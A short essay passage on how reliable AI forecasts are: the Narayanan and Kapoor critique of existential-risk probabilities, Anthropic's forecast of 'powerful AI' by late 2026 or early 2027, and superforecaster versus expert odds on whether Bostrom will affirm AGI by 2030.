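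In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity don't come from a validated method. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. But predicted dates for AGI have a similar weakness, because there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to check a method against.

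The date of one important forecast is only months away. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, quoted by Redwood Research, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. People will probably disagree about whether the forecast came true, because most fields have no agreed test for that level of ability.

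A question in FRI's tournament with a clearer answer is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will hardly help anyone choose between the two groups, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and experts 91%.
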